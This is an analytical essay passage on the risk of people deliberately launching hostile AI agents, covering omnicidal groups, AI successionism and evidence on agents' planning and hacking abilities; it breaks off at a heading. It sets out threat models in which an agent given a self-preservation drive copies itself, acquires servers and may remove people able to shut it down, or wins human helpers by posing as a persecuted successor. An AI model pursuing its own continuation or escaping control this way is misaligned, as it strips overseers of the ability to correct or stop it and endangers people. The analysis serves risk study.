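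Most violent actors need some people to survive. The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland for people who would live there, and a government that wants territory or power needs people to rule. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they expect to live on. Anyone who wants literal extinction must want their own death as well as everyone else's, and Torres found no notable group that wanted both. Heaven's Gate, an American cult whose 39 members killed themselves in 1997 in the belief that they would board a spacecraft, did not attack anyone else.

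Kallenborn and Ackerman think that, among eight billion people, a few individuals will almost inevitably come to see killing everyone as the solution to their troubles. Severe depression, delusions or a private belief system could lead someone to this view. A group would need a shared ideology that leads to extinction, and there are far fewer such ideologies than individuals who could reach that conclusion. They find this reassuring because a group currently has a much better chance than one person of doing harm on that scale.

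Counting every group that uses apocalyptic language as omnicidal would greatly exaggerate how many groups want humanity dead. Meggitt (2020), cited by FJehn, warns that groups such as the Islamic State argue internally about the apocalypse and talk about it more or less as their fortunes change, sometimes to recruit or keep members.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas, is the usual example of a group that tried to end the world. It had money and trained scientists. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in Japan's parliament, it turned to violence. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a machine to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members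 released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological weapons programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government. It failed despite the cult's money and enthusiasm, and repeated failures did not persuade the cult to give up. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the difficulties in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), using accounts from key insiders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, partly explained the failure in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), saying that someone with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a feel for laboratory work that comes only with practice.

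The cult's larger plan was also weak because it needed governments to go to war with each other, and the subway attack gave none of them a reason to. Kallenborn and Ackerman see the same weakness in any scheme to provoke a nuclear war, which depends on leaders reacting in just the way the terrorists need.

It is doubtful that Aum wanted humanity dead. FJehn summarises interviews that the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer held with members after the attack, some of them in prison. He concluded that they expected outside powers to cause a nuclear apocalypse, and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman instead describe a cult trying to start the war itself. On either account the members expected to survive, so they would have had no use for an agent with the goal of killing everyone. They might well have wanted one that could start a war, and such a war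 could have killed far more people than they intended.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and wrecked the clinic. Unlike the members of Aum Shinrikyo, he seems to have wanted all of humanity to die.

The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which summarises an FBI affidavit, attributes Bartkus's attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". It explains this as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that it is best not to exist. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) quotes a recording, cited in the criminal complaint, in which Bartkus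 allegedly said, "Basically I'm anti-life."

*Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) distinguishes three views that the official summary treats as one. Anti-natalists think it wrong to have children. Pro-mortalists think it desirable to stop existing, and may encourage suicide, but oppose harming others. Efilists (from "life" spelled backwards) think it would be good to exterminate all conscious beings. Bartkus called himself a pro-mortalist and used the terms interchangeably, but Pozzoli classes him as an efilist because his audio recording spoke of ridding the planet of "the disease of life". *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) defines pro-mortalism more harshly, as the view that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, whether or not they choose to, so the label "pro-mortalist" alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a person is.

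Bartkus's motive resembles negative utilitarianism, and his ultimate aim went beyond human extinction. An efilist who thought it through might not want an agent that killed only humans, because wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to end it. The bombing itself had the much smaller aim of publicity, which is useful only while there are people to persuade. He said in the recording that he wanted "to get people's attention", and he built a website and tried to livestream the attack.

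His reported use of AI was ordinary misuse, and public accounts do not mention any attempt to set up an agent. According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat application show that he researched how to make powerful explosions in January, nearly four months before the attack. Three days after that research, Daniel Park, the man accused of supplying him with chemicals, came to stay. Neither the department nor Ding and colleagues name the application or report its answers, so it is unclear whether the chatbot refused, helped or repeated what a search engine would have found. The allegations about Park never came to trial because he died in custody on 24 June 2025 (Weber and Durkin Richer, 2025, *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*).

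The case is still the best evidence for the first premise. Someone who hoped for the end of all life was willing to kill and die for that belief, and he already used AI. Most efilists have done nothing like this, and their main Reddit forum, now banned, had rules against violent speech. However, Pozzoli notes that some prominent efilists have justified or advocated violence.

### The apocalyptic residual

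Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" calls people who would destroy civilisation the "apocalyptic residual". *Civilizational vulnerabilities* quotes his definition of them as actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". The definition covers Kaczynski as well as Bartkus, so it is not limited to people who want everyone dead.

The residual is one part of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world with limited means of preventing crime, no reliable way to solve global problems together and a wide range of human motives. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing in such a world, some inventions will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. This could happen, for example, if a very destructive technology became very easy to use, a case he calls "easy nukes". *The vulnerable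 world hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes the definition of this case, in which the residual's actions are enough to bring about the devastation. A sufficiently capable AI agent that obeyed any user would be such a technology.

Bostrom thinks the residual exists because people are diverse. In a passage that *Vulnerable world hypothesis* reproduces, he argues that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. This is persuasive for a single act such as pressing a button. It is less persuasive for a long project that requires one person to be misanthropic, patient, technically skilled and secretive, because each added requirement shrinks the fraction, and in a finite population the number of such people can reach zero. The argument also doesn't show how large the residual is.

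### The arithmetic of rare actors

The expected number of people who would launch a capable hostile agent because they want humanity dead can be written as a product:

expected launches = N × w × a × c

N is the world's population, w is the share who want humanity dead, a is the share of those who would act on that wish, and c is the share of those willing to act who have access to an agent that is both compliant and capable enough. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the formula.

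If 1 in 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people wanted humanity dead, that would be 80,000 people. If 1 in 1,000 of them would act on the wish, that would leave 80, and if 1 in 100 of those had access to a suitable AI agent, the expected number of launches would be 0.8. If each person's chance of launching an agent is small and independent of the others', the chance of at least one launch is about 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 per cent.

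Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold, so the result depends most on the factor with the widest range of believable values. The table varies one factor at a time, with the others at their middle values. The ranges are invented too, though they reflect how much evidence there could be about each factor.

| Factor | Middle value | Range | Expected launches |
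|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the wish (w) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 to 8 |
| Share of those who would act (a) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.0008 to 80 |
| Share of those with access (c) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.08 to 8 |

The share of people wanting humanity dead who would act on it has the widest range because hardly anything is known about it. Across that range, the chance of at least one launch runs from less than 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Nobody has ever had a working way to kill everyone, so there is no record of how many people with the wish would decline to use one. One person in Palm Springs acted violently on efilist beliefs, but a rate can't be calculated from that case without knowing how many efilists there are.

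Researchers could ask people whether they want to end the world, though the answers would depend heavily on what counts as wanting it. A forum post, *The desire to end the world*, claims that the desire is common but suppressed, and points to the popularity of films about the apocalypse. Commenters replied that people may watch these films because they are gripping. One added that people with a lasting wish to end the world would act while it was still hard to do, long before it became easy enough for someone to do in a flash of anger. This is a good reason to count only lasting wishes, which are surely much rarer than violent fantasies.

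Access is the factor that can change fastest. Suppose that only 5,000 employees of AI companies could use a capable enough model without safeguards. With the same invented shares for the wish and for acting on it, the expected number of launches would be 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Publishing the model's weights could multiply that number by many thousands, even if people's motives stayed the same. Access is certainly easier to control than motives, but motives still matter, since the product is zero if nobody has the wish. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a forum post that extends Torres's list, therefore overstates the importance of access when it claims that once dangerous technology spreads, only the number of people who have it will matter. If no agent is capable enough, c is zero, and so is the product.

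The shares also have to be conditional, as in the formula. Multiplying the share of all people who want humanity dead by the share of all people with AI skills would assume that the two are unrelated. Isolated and troubled people may be less likely than average to have such skills. But Torres cites a finding that well-educated men who were good with technology were the largest group of members in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement.

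### Lone extremists, incompetents and pranksters

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm on an existential scale in the near to medium term, because few people want to and those who do have always lacked the means. FJehn describes Sandberg and Nelson's (2020) model of biological attacks, in which an attacker must complete a series of difficult steps, from having the idea to evading capture. Weak actors are more numerous, but the model suggests that a few powerful ones are more likely to complete every step. FJehn concludes that companies and governments endanger the world far more than terrorists do, even though they don't want to destroy it.

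Isolation is a further obstacle for people who want humanity dead. Two months before the bombing, Park posted in an anti-natalist forum that he was looking for like-minded people near his home to start protests or other events. According to Ding and colleagues, nobody replied publicly. Someone who has to recruit a chemist, a programmer and a fundraiser to help kill everyone will probably find none of them, and each person he approaches might go to the police.

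Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that destroying humanity would take a group, because few ideologies would unite one around extinction. An AI agent could weaken this protection, because it can plan, write code and raise money without sharing its owner's ideology, and the owner can start more copies instead of finding more believers. They recognised part of this in 2023, noting that a terrorist could build a superintelligent AI and ignore advice on making it safe, and that a radicalised computer scientist with access to a large data centre would be a serious insider threat. They put the immediate risk at zero because no superintelligent AI existed.

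The reply works only to the extent that the agent has the competence its owner lacks. An owner who cannot judge a plan cannot tell a good agent from one that produces confident nonsense, and someone still has to pay for the computers and obtain a compliant model. The agent would also have to make up for the laboratory skill that Aum lacked, which written advice alone might not do.

Pranksters also complicate the formula, because they would launch an agent without wanting it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT's anonymous creator may have been one. If 1 person in a million would tell an agent to destroy humanity as a joke, and 1 in 100 of those had access to a capable one, there would be 80 launches, a hundred times as many as the omnicidal actors in the earlier example. In a related calculation about accidents, Torres finds that if 500 people each had a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance of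 pressing it by mistake in a decade, the chance that at least one would press it is about 99 per cent.

Someone who gives an agent the goal of destroying humanity as a joke is less dangerous than a fanatic in several ways. He is unlikely to spend money on the agent or hide it from the authorities, and he would presumably try to stop it if it began to succeed. Most people would also give up the joke once they believed it could work. Such jokes are most dangerous when agents have become capable but people still think the prompt is harmless. The agent receives the same goal whether or not its owner means it, and an owner who changes his mind may no longer be able to stop it.

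## People who welcome replacement by AI

Successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. A person can hold this view without hating anyone. Successionists include famous computer scientists and employees of companies that train the strongest models, whereas people who want to kill everyone are mostly isolated and have few resources.

The journalist Sigal Samuel met a group of them for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that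 the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing. A biologist in the same conversation hoped that people would merge with AI instead, and accepted that only a select group would make it through the change.

### Four versions of the view

Talk of succession covers at least four claims:

- AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does.
- Replacement is acceptable if the successor is worthy.
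- Replacement by a worthy successor is better than human survival.
- Humans should be removed.

A person can expect AI to replace people and still dread it, so expecting it does not make someone a successionist. In the essay *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI employee imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people, even people working with AI. Human managers would only slow such a company down, and competition would push them to give up control. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. He thinks many people in the technology industry silently assume something like this, and he does not welcome that future.

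*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit's critique of the view, quotes people who sound more cheerful about it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form", and said he was therefore less alarmed than many. He accepted replacement because he saw it as an inheritance rather than a loss. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also compares AI systems to children. Parents guide and teach them, he says, but "ultimately, they grow into their own beings". Sutton is rejecting permanent human control, but his comparison doesn't imply that people should die, since parents usually live alongside their grown children for decades.

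Faggella goes further. At the symposium he described consciousness as a flame that humanity carries like a torch, and asked whether AI might carry it better. On Twitter he wrote, "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". He evidently thinks a worthy successor would be better than humans going on as they are. But his test of worthiness gives him a reason to oppose an AI that feels nothing or can only kill.

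The philosopher Derek Shiller reached a more extreme conclusion in his 2017 article "In Defense of Artificial Replacement". He argued that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the sacrifice to themselves is comparatively small. He concluded that if people become able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, they should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to beings with better lives. A massacre would plainly fail his condition that the sacrifice be comparatively small, but a population that chose to have no more children might meet it. How dangerous a successionist is therefore depends more on the means he would accept than on how extreme his conclusion sounds.

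Critics often cite Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, but the evidence about his views comes from other people's reports. Samuel repeats a story in which Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. A secondhand remark from an argument cannot show which of the four claims Page held, if any.

The British philosopher Nick Land may come closest to wanting humans gone. According to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, Land sees capitalism as uniquely able to help bring about human extinction and our replacement by an artificial superintelligence. This is a summary of a summary, from a site that plainly dislikes the idea. On this account, Land relies on markets to bring this about, and nobody has to give an AI any instructions.

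The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is closer to indifference than to a wish for extinction. Kulveit quotes Verdon's argument that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. Even if the physics is right, it only describes what tends to happen. Turning a great deal of free energy into entropy doesn't make something good, since a forest fire does that too.

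Letting AI make decisions is different from letting it replace people, because people could lose their authority and still live long, comfortable lives. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises a late 2026 report by the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought humans will and should safely hand over authority. Anthropic disputed the report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a reply in which Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". The dispute was about who should govern, and neither side proposed a world without people.

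### The argument for replacement

The case for successionism can be put in three premises:

1. What gives a being moral value is its mind, for example its capacity to feel and to care about things, and not its species.
2. AI minds could have more of this value than human minds, because there could be more of them, or because they could have longer, happier or deeper lives.
3. A world that contains more value is better, even if different beings enjoy it.

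If all three are true, replacing humanity with such minds could be a gain.

Many people who have never heard of successionism accept something like the first premise, since they would think it wrong to torture an intelligent visitor from another planet. Kulveit thinks much of successionism's appeal here comes from campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, which taught people to distrust anyone who cares only about his own kind. Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Successionists can reply that any group could use the same argument to exclude outsiders. But people could accept that AI minds have value and still decline to make way for them, just as a mother can rescue her own child first without denying that the neighbour's child matters.

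The third premise comes from utilitarianism, the best-known form of which aims to maximise total wellbeing. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development hold or lean towards this view, and warns that they might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Someone can reject the premise without contempt for machines, for example by holding that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody who would exist either way. On that view, the happiness of AIs not yet built cannot make up for the deaths of the people they would replace.

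Even if the premises are all true, they support creating AI minds but do not show that humans must die out. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines able to spread through the solar system could leave people the whole planet and give up almost nothing. Shiller's argument avoids this difficulty only because it concerns the resources of one planet. A successionist might add that humans would interfere with the machines or mistreat them. That would be a reason to limit what humans can do, but it would not justify extinction.

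#### Uncertainty about machine consciousness

Nobody knows whether an AI system can feel anything. If it can't, a universe full of active machines might contain nothing of value. Kulveit adds that people don't yet understand consciousness or value well, so replacing humanity could destroy, perhaps permanently, things that nobody has learned to describe.

A successionist can answer with expected value. Say a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is worth 100 if the machines are conscious and 0 if they are not. With a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious, replacing humanity now is worth 10 on average, ten times as much as keeping it. But people could also wait until they know. They would then hand over only if the machines turned out to be conscious, and would otherwise keep their own future, which gives

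0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

With these invented numbers, waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.9 on the same scale. Assigning a larger value to the AI future would not strengthen the case for immediate replacement, because it would raise both totals equally.

Supporters of replacement could still reply that the question may never be answered, so waiting for an answer could mean never handing over. They could also reply that conscious machines might suffer under human control during the delay. The second worry is serious, and Kulveit himself calls it unsound to flatly deny that AI could deserve moral concern. But it is at least as strong a reason to treat machines well, or not to build them yet, as it is to replace people.

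#### The rights of people now alive

Most people want their children to inherit the future, so Kulveit concludes that successionists could achieve their goal mainly by force or trickery, and that neither would justify replacing humanity. He also says that people alive now have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later.

Successionists can say that replacement need not harm anyone. If people freely chose to have no children, or chose AI companions and heirs, humanity would end without anyone being killed. They can also point out that no generation asks its descendants for permission before shaping the world they will live in. Voluntary extinction would violate nobody's rights, but it would need practically everyone to agree, because humanity would continue if even a few thousand people kept having children. A successionist who insisted on extinction would have to stop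 them.

#### Human continuity

Kulveit says that going extinct would betray the generations who struggled and suffered to bring humanity this far. He also thinks that people could become far wiser, individually or together. A later and wiser humanity's choice to hand over to AI would be very different from a handover today that nobody had properly chosen.

Successionists reply that humanity will change anyway, and that our descendants in a million years may have less in common with us than an AI that learned from our books. Samuel accepts much of this. She thinks classical humanism has no good answer to how people should decide which changes to themselves they want, and she says its defenders are wrong to treat "human" as a fixed category. Still, replacement is a large step beyond change. When people change slowly, each generation raises the next and has some say in what it becomes. The researcher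 who was cheerful about extinction would keep only the record of human life.

Kulveit accuses successionists of conflating two claims. The first, which is hard to refute, is that some kind of succession might someday be desirable. The second is that the kind most likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good. The argument from minds gives some support to the first claim but almost none to the second, since commercial competition does not select AI systems for having rich inner lives.

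### Michael Druggan and xAI

Michael Druggan worked for Musk's xAI until the summer of 2025. He belonged to what he called the "worthy successor" movement, and in his posts on X he seemed to shift between very different versions of successionism.

In one post he wrote that it was fine to "pass the torch" to a new most intelligent species. When another user said they would prefer their child to live, he answered, "Selfish tbh." But when someone accused him of treating extinction as a benefit, he replied that in his ideal future humans would coexist peacefully with superintelligence. He said he did not think extinction was good in itself, but that superintelligence was valuable enough to be worth the risk.

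These statements are less contradictory than they look. Druggan prefers coexistence but would accept replacement, and he does not call for anyone's removal. His reasoning shows why his indifference to the risk could still be dangerous. Tech Issues Today, a technology news site, quotes his argument that it would be extremely selfish to stop a future AI from existing if it might matter morally 10^100 times as much as one person, even if that AI put him and those closest to him in danger.

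The huge number does nearly all the work in that argument. If each of the world's 8 billion people counts as 1, humanity counts as 8 × 10^9. On a simple expected-value calculation, it would then be worth sacrificing everyone to raise the chance of such an AI by anything more than

8 × 10^9 / 10^100 = 8 × 10^−91

No evidence could rule out a chance that small, so someone who reasoned this way could justify almost any gamble. And nothing supports the figure of 10^100, which Druggan introduced as a hypothetical. The same reasoning would justify the opposite policy given an equally imaginary AI whose suffering was 10^100 times as bad.

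Druggan announced on X that he had left xAI "as a result of things I posted" about his stance on the philosophy of AI. Tech Issues Today reports that xAI fired him, and the website PUPUWEB says that Musk responded to the news with "Philosophical disagreements". Musk's reply fits Druggan's account, but neither site quotes a formal statement from the company. Druggan therefore seems to have lost his job over his posts, though the details depend on his word. The coverage does not suggest that he took, released or tampered with a model.

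Musk had recently made a remark that people could mistake for successionism. Fortune (2025) reports that at the launch of xAI's Grok 4, he predicted AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Being resigned to a bad outcome, or curious about it, is different from thinking it acceptable because the successor matters more.

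### The claim that a tenth of AI researchers accept extinction

Druggan's departure helped to spread the claim that about 10 per cent of AI researchers would accept human extinction if a superior AI took over. Tech Issues Today attributes the claim to Reddit commenters and calls the figure a "supposed" 10 per cent, while PUPUWEB repeats "about 10%". Neither cites a survey. The figure can be traced only to the Reddit discussion and has no known survey behind it, so it should not be treated as a measurement.

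It may come partly from confusion with surveys on a different question. In one described by IFLScience, 2,778 AI researchers were asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent put the chance above 10 per cent. Those answers are forecasts, and the researchers who gave them may be horrified by the prospect.

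Headlines blur the same distinction between expecting, accepting and wanting replacement. Landymore's article *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses an essay by David A. Price on people in the industry whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". In the text, Landymore writes that some of them are "pretty okay with" replacement, which is much milder than hoping for it.

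The better evidence is anecdotal. Qureshi summarises a podcast interview with a writer who has talked to many AI researchers and found that a smaller group of them hold what she calls "successionist-lite" views. They are indifferent to a future in which AIs run things, or even prefer it. Samuel says successionism is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential, but her own report contains some evidence against this. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

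If Kulveit's main argument is right, the view should be more common inside AI companies than outside. He argues that many people who build AI have heard that it could be catastrophic but also want to see themselves as good. Successionism relieves this discomfort by presenting the possible catastrophe as progress and the people who build AI as heroes. He expects the pressure to resolve this conflict to be strongest for those closest to the most advanced systems. The explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and most builders could ease the same discomfort by telling themselves that the risk is low or that their company is the responsible one. One commenter objected that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair, and explaining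 why a belief spreads does not show whether it is true.

### What a successionist might do

The argument about hostile agents depends on there being people who want humanity dead, or want AI to take its place, and who would act on that wish. Successionists have a version of this wish, but they could act on it in quite different ways, most of which would not create a hostile agent.

| Act | What the AI then pursues | Why people might die | Would it help to leave the AI alone? |
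|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an AI without restraints | Whatever its training or its users supply | Someone asks it for harm, or harm is a side effect | It depends on the goal |
| Giving it a drive to preserve itself | Its own continued operation | People try to shut it down, or compete with it for resources | Perhaps |
| Ordering it to destroy humanity | Human extinction | Killing them is the goal | No |

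Hendrycks and colleagues' term "unleashing" covers all three, but only the order to destroy humanity produces a hostile agent in the sense used here. Most successionists would have little reason to give that order, because they want a successor with a valuable life of its own, and an agent built for extermination would have nothing left to do once it succeeded. Sutton and Moravec compare AIs to children, which suggests letting an AI make its own choices. The most likely exception is someone who is certain that humans would destroy or enslave a worthy AI, and who therefore sees killing them as defending it.

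A successionist would more naturally give an agent a drive for self-preservation than a goal of destroying humanity. He could write the drive into the system prompt or train it into the weights, perhaps believing that any being of moral worth should be able to protect itself. The agent might then earn money, rent servers and copy itself to other machines. A competent hostile agent would probably do the same at first, so observers might find it hard to tell the two apart. People could later offer a self-preserving agent a truce or guarantee it some computers, while an agent with the goal of killing everyone would accept such an offer only as a trick. But a truce would offer little protection if the self-preserving agent decided it was safest to remove everyone able to switch it off.

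Their most serious contribution to the risk may be indirect. If an employee published the weights of a leading hosted model because he thought AI should be free, people who want everyone dead could remove its refusals and give it the goal of destroying humanity, without either side needing to know about the other.

This combination could be more likely than a single insider who does both. Suppose, as before, that 5,000 employees have access to a capable model without safeguards and that 1 person in 100,000 wants humanity dead. The expected number of such employees is 0.05. If 1 employee in 100 were a successionist, there would be 50 of them, a thousand times as many. These shares are invented too, and nearly all 50 might be horrified at the idea of leaking a model. Even so, a company that screened its staff only for hatred of humanity would miss the successionists.

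Successionists could also weaken the defences against an agent that someone else made. The writer in Qureshi's summary says it is hard to advance safety policy when prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control. Samuel reports that people from think tanks that shape American AI policy attended Faggella's symposium, though they may not have agreed with him.

An escaped agent might also find willing helpers. Kulveit notes that some personas of GPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A hostile agent that needed someone to rent a server or sign for a delivery would do better to describe itself as a persecuted successor to humanity than to announce its goal, as ChaosGPT did.

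## How capable a deliberately hostile agent could be

A person who wants humanity dead can do little with an agent as inept as ChaosGPT, which searched the web and posted two tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues called it merely a warning in 2023 because it could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. AI agents have since become much better at all three. The best break into simulated company networks without help and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person two working days. However, most of this evidence comes from models that companies host, and testers often switched off the safeguards first.

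### Planning and long tasks

The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can handle and occasionally updates its chart of the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chart uses the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or work on it all day.

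Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

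GPT-4, the better of the two models that Auto-GPT could use, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, about 270 times GPT-4's. That is eight doublings in roughly three years, or one every four and a half months. The 2025 paper found a slower rate of one doubling every seven months since 2019, but noted that the trend might have already sped up.

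METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes an earlier set of tasks that ranged from one second to 16 hours. Researchers cannot use a set with few or no tasks longer than that to find where a very capable model starts to fail. METR (2026) later moved to a new set, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, so the rise in time horizons since GPT-4 does not depend on one choice of tasks.

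An agent with a long horizon may still fail at much longer projects. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1, a value chosen for simplicity. The agent would then complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks but only 9 per cent of tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The 9 per cent estimate holds only if the curve keeps its shape for tasks far longer than those METR used to fit it.

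METR's tasks all involve software or research, and METR notes that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. ChaosGPT failed mainly because it chose useless steps, such as announcing its plans on Twitter. Software tasks specify what the agent must produce, so a high score is only weak evidence that an agent would choose useful steps if it were told only to destroy humanity.

### Breaking into computers

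The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company with about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step route through this network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step hacking test, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a test on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is more directly relevant to physical harm, because industrial control systems run equipment such as pumps and power stations.

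The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects because it had no defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Nobody planted a way into the new network, which had automated protection on its machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators.

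AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

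AISI gave the models one objective, to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and no instructions on how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools. ChaosGPT could not recover when a search led nowhere. An agent that can work out why an attack failed and devise another has overcome much of that weakness, at least in this kind of work.

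The test also had serious limits. No human or AI security team was watching the network. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models therefore started from a "position of assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials. The result is good evidence that the models could take over a network from that position, but weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

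In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, and that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the results as a lower bound, and better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on them.

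Tests on real software and hardware products gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 per cent respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, and AISI said its own results supported that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". Someone who made a hostile agent would give it that kind of goal. But the rating concerns attacks on computers, and a goal such as "take control of this network" is far more definite than destroying humanity.

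Criminals and other attackers already use AI agents in less ambitious ways. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attacks exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than ordinary attacks. Persistence would be particularly useful to a hostile agent, since it could keep trying old weaknesses on thousands of networks.

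### The Hugging Face incident

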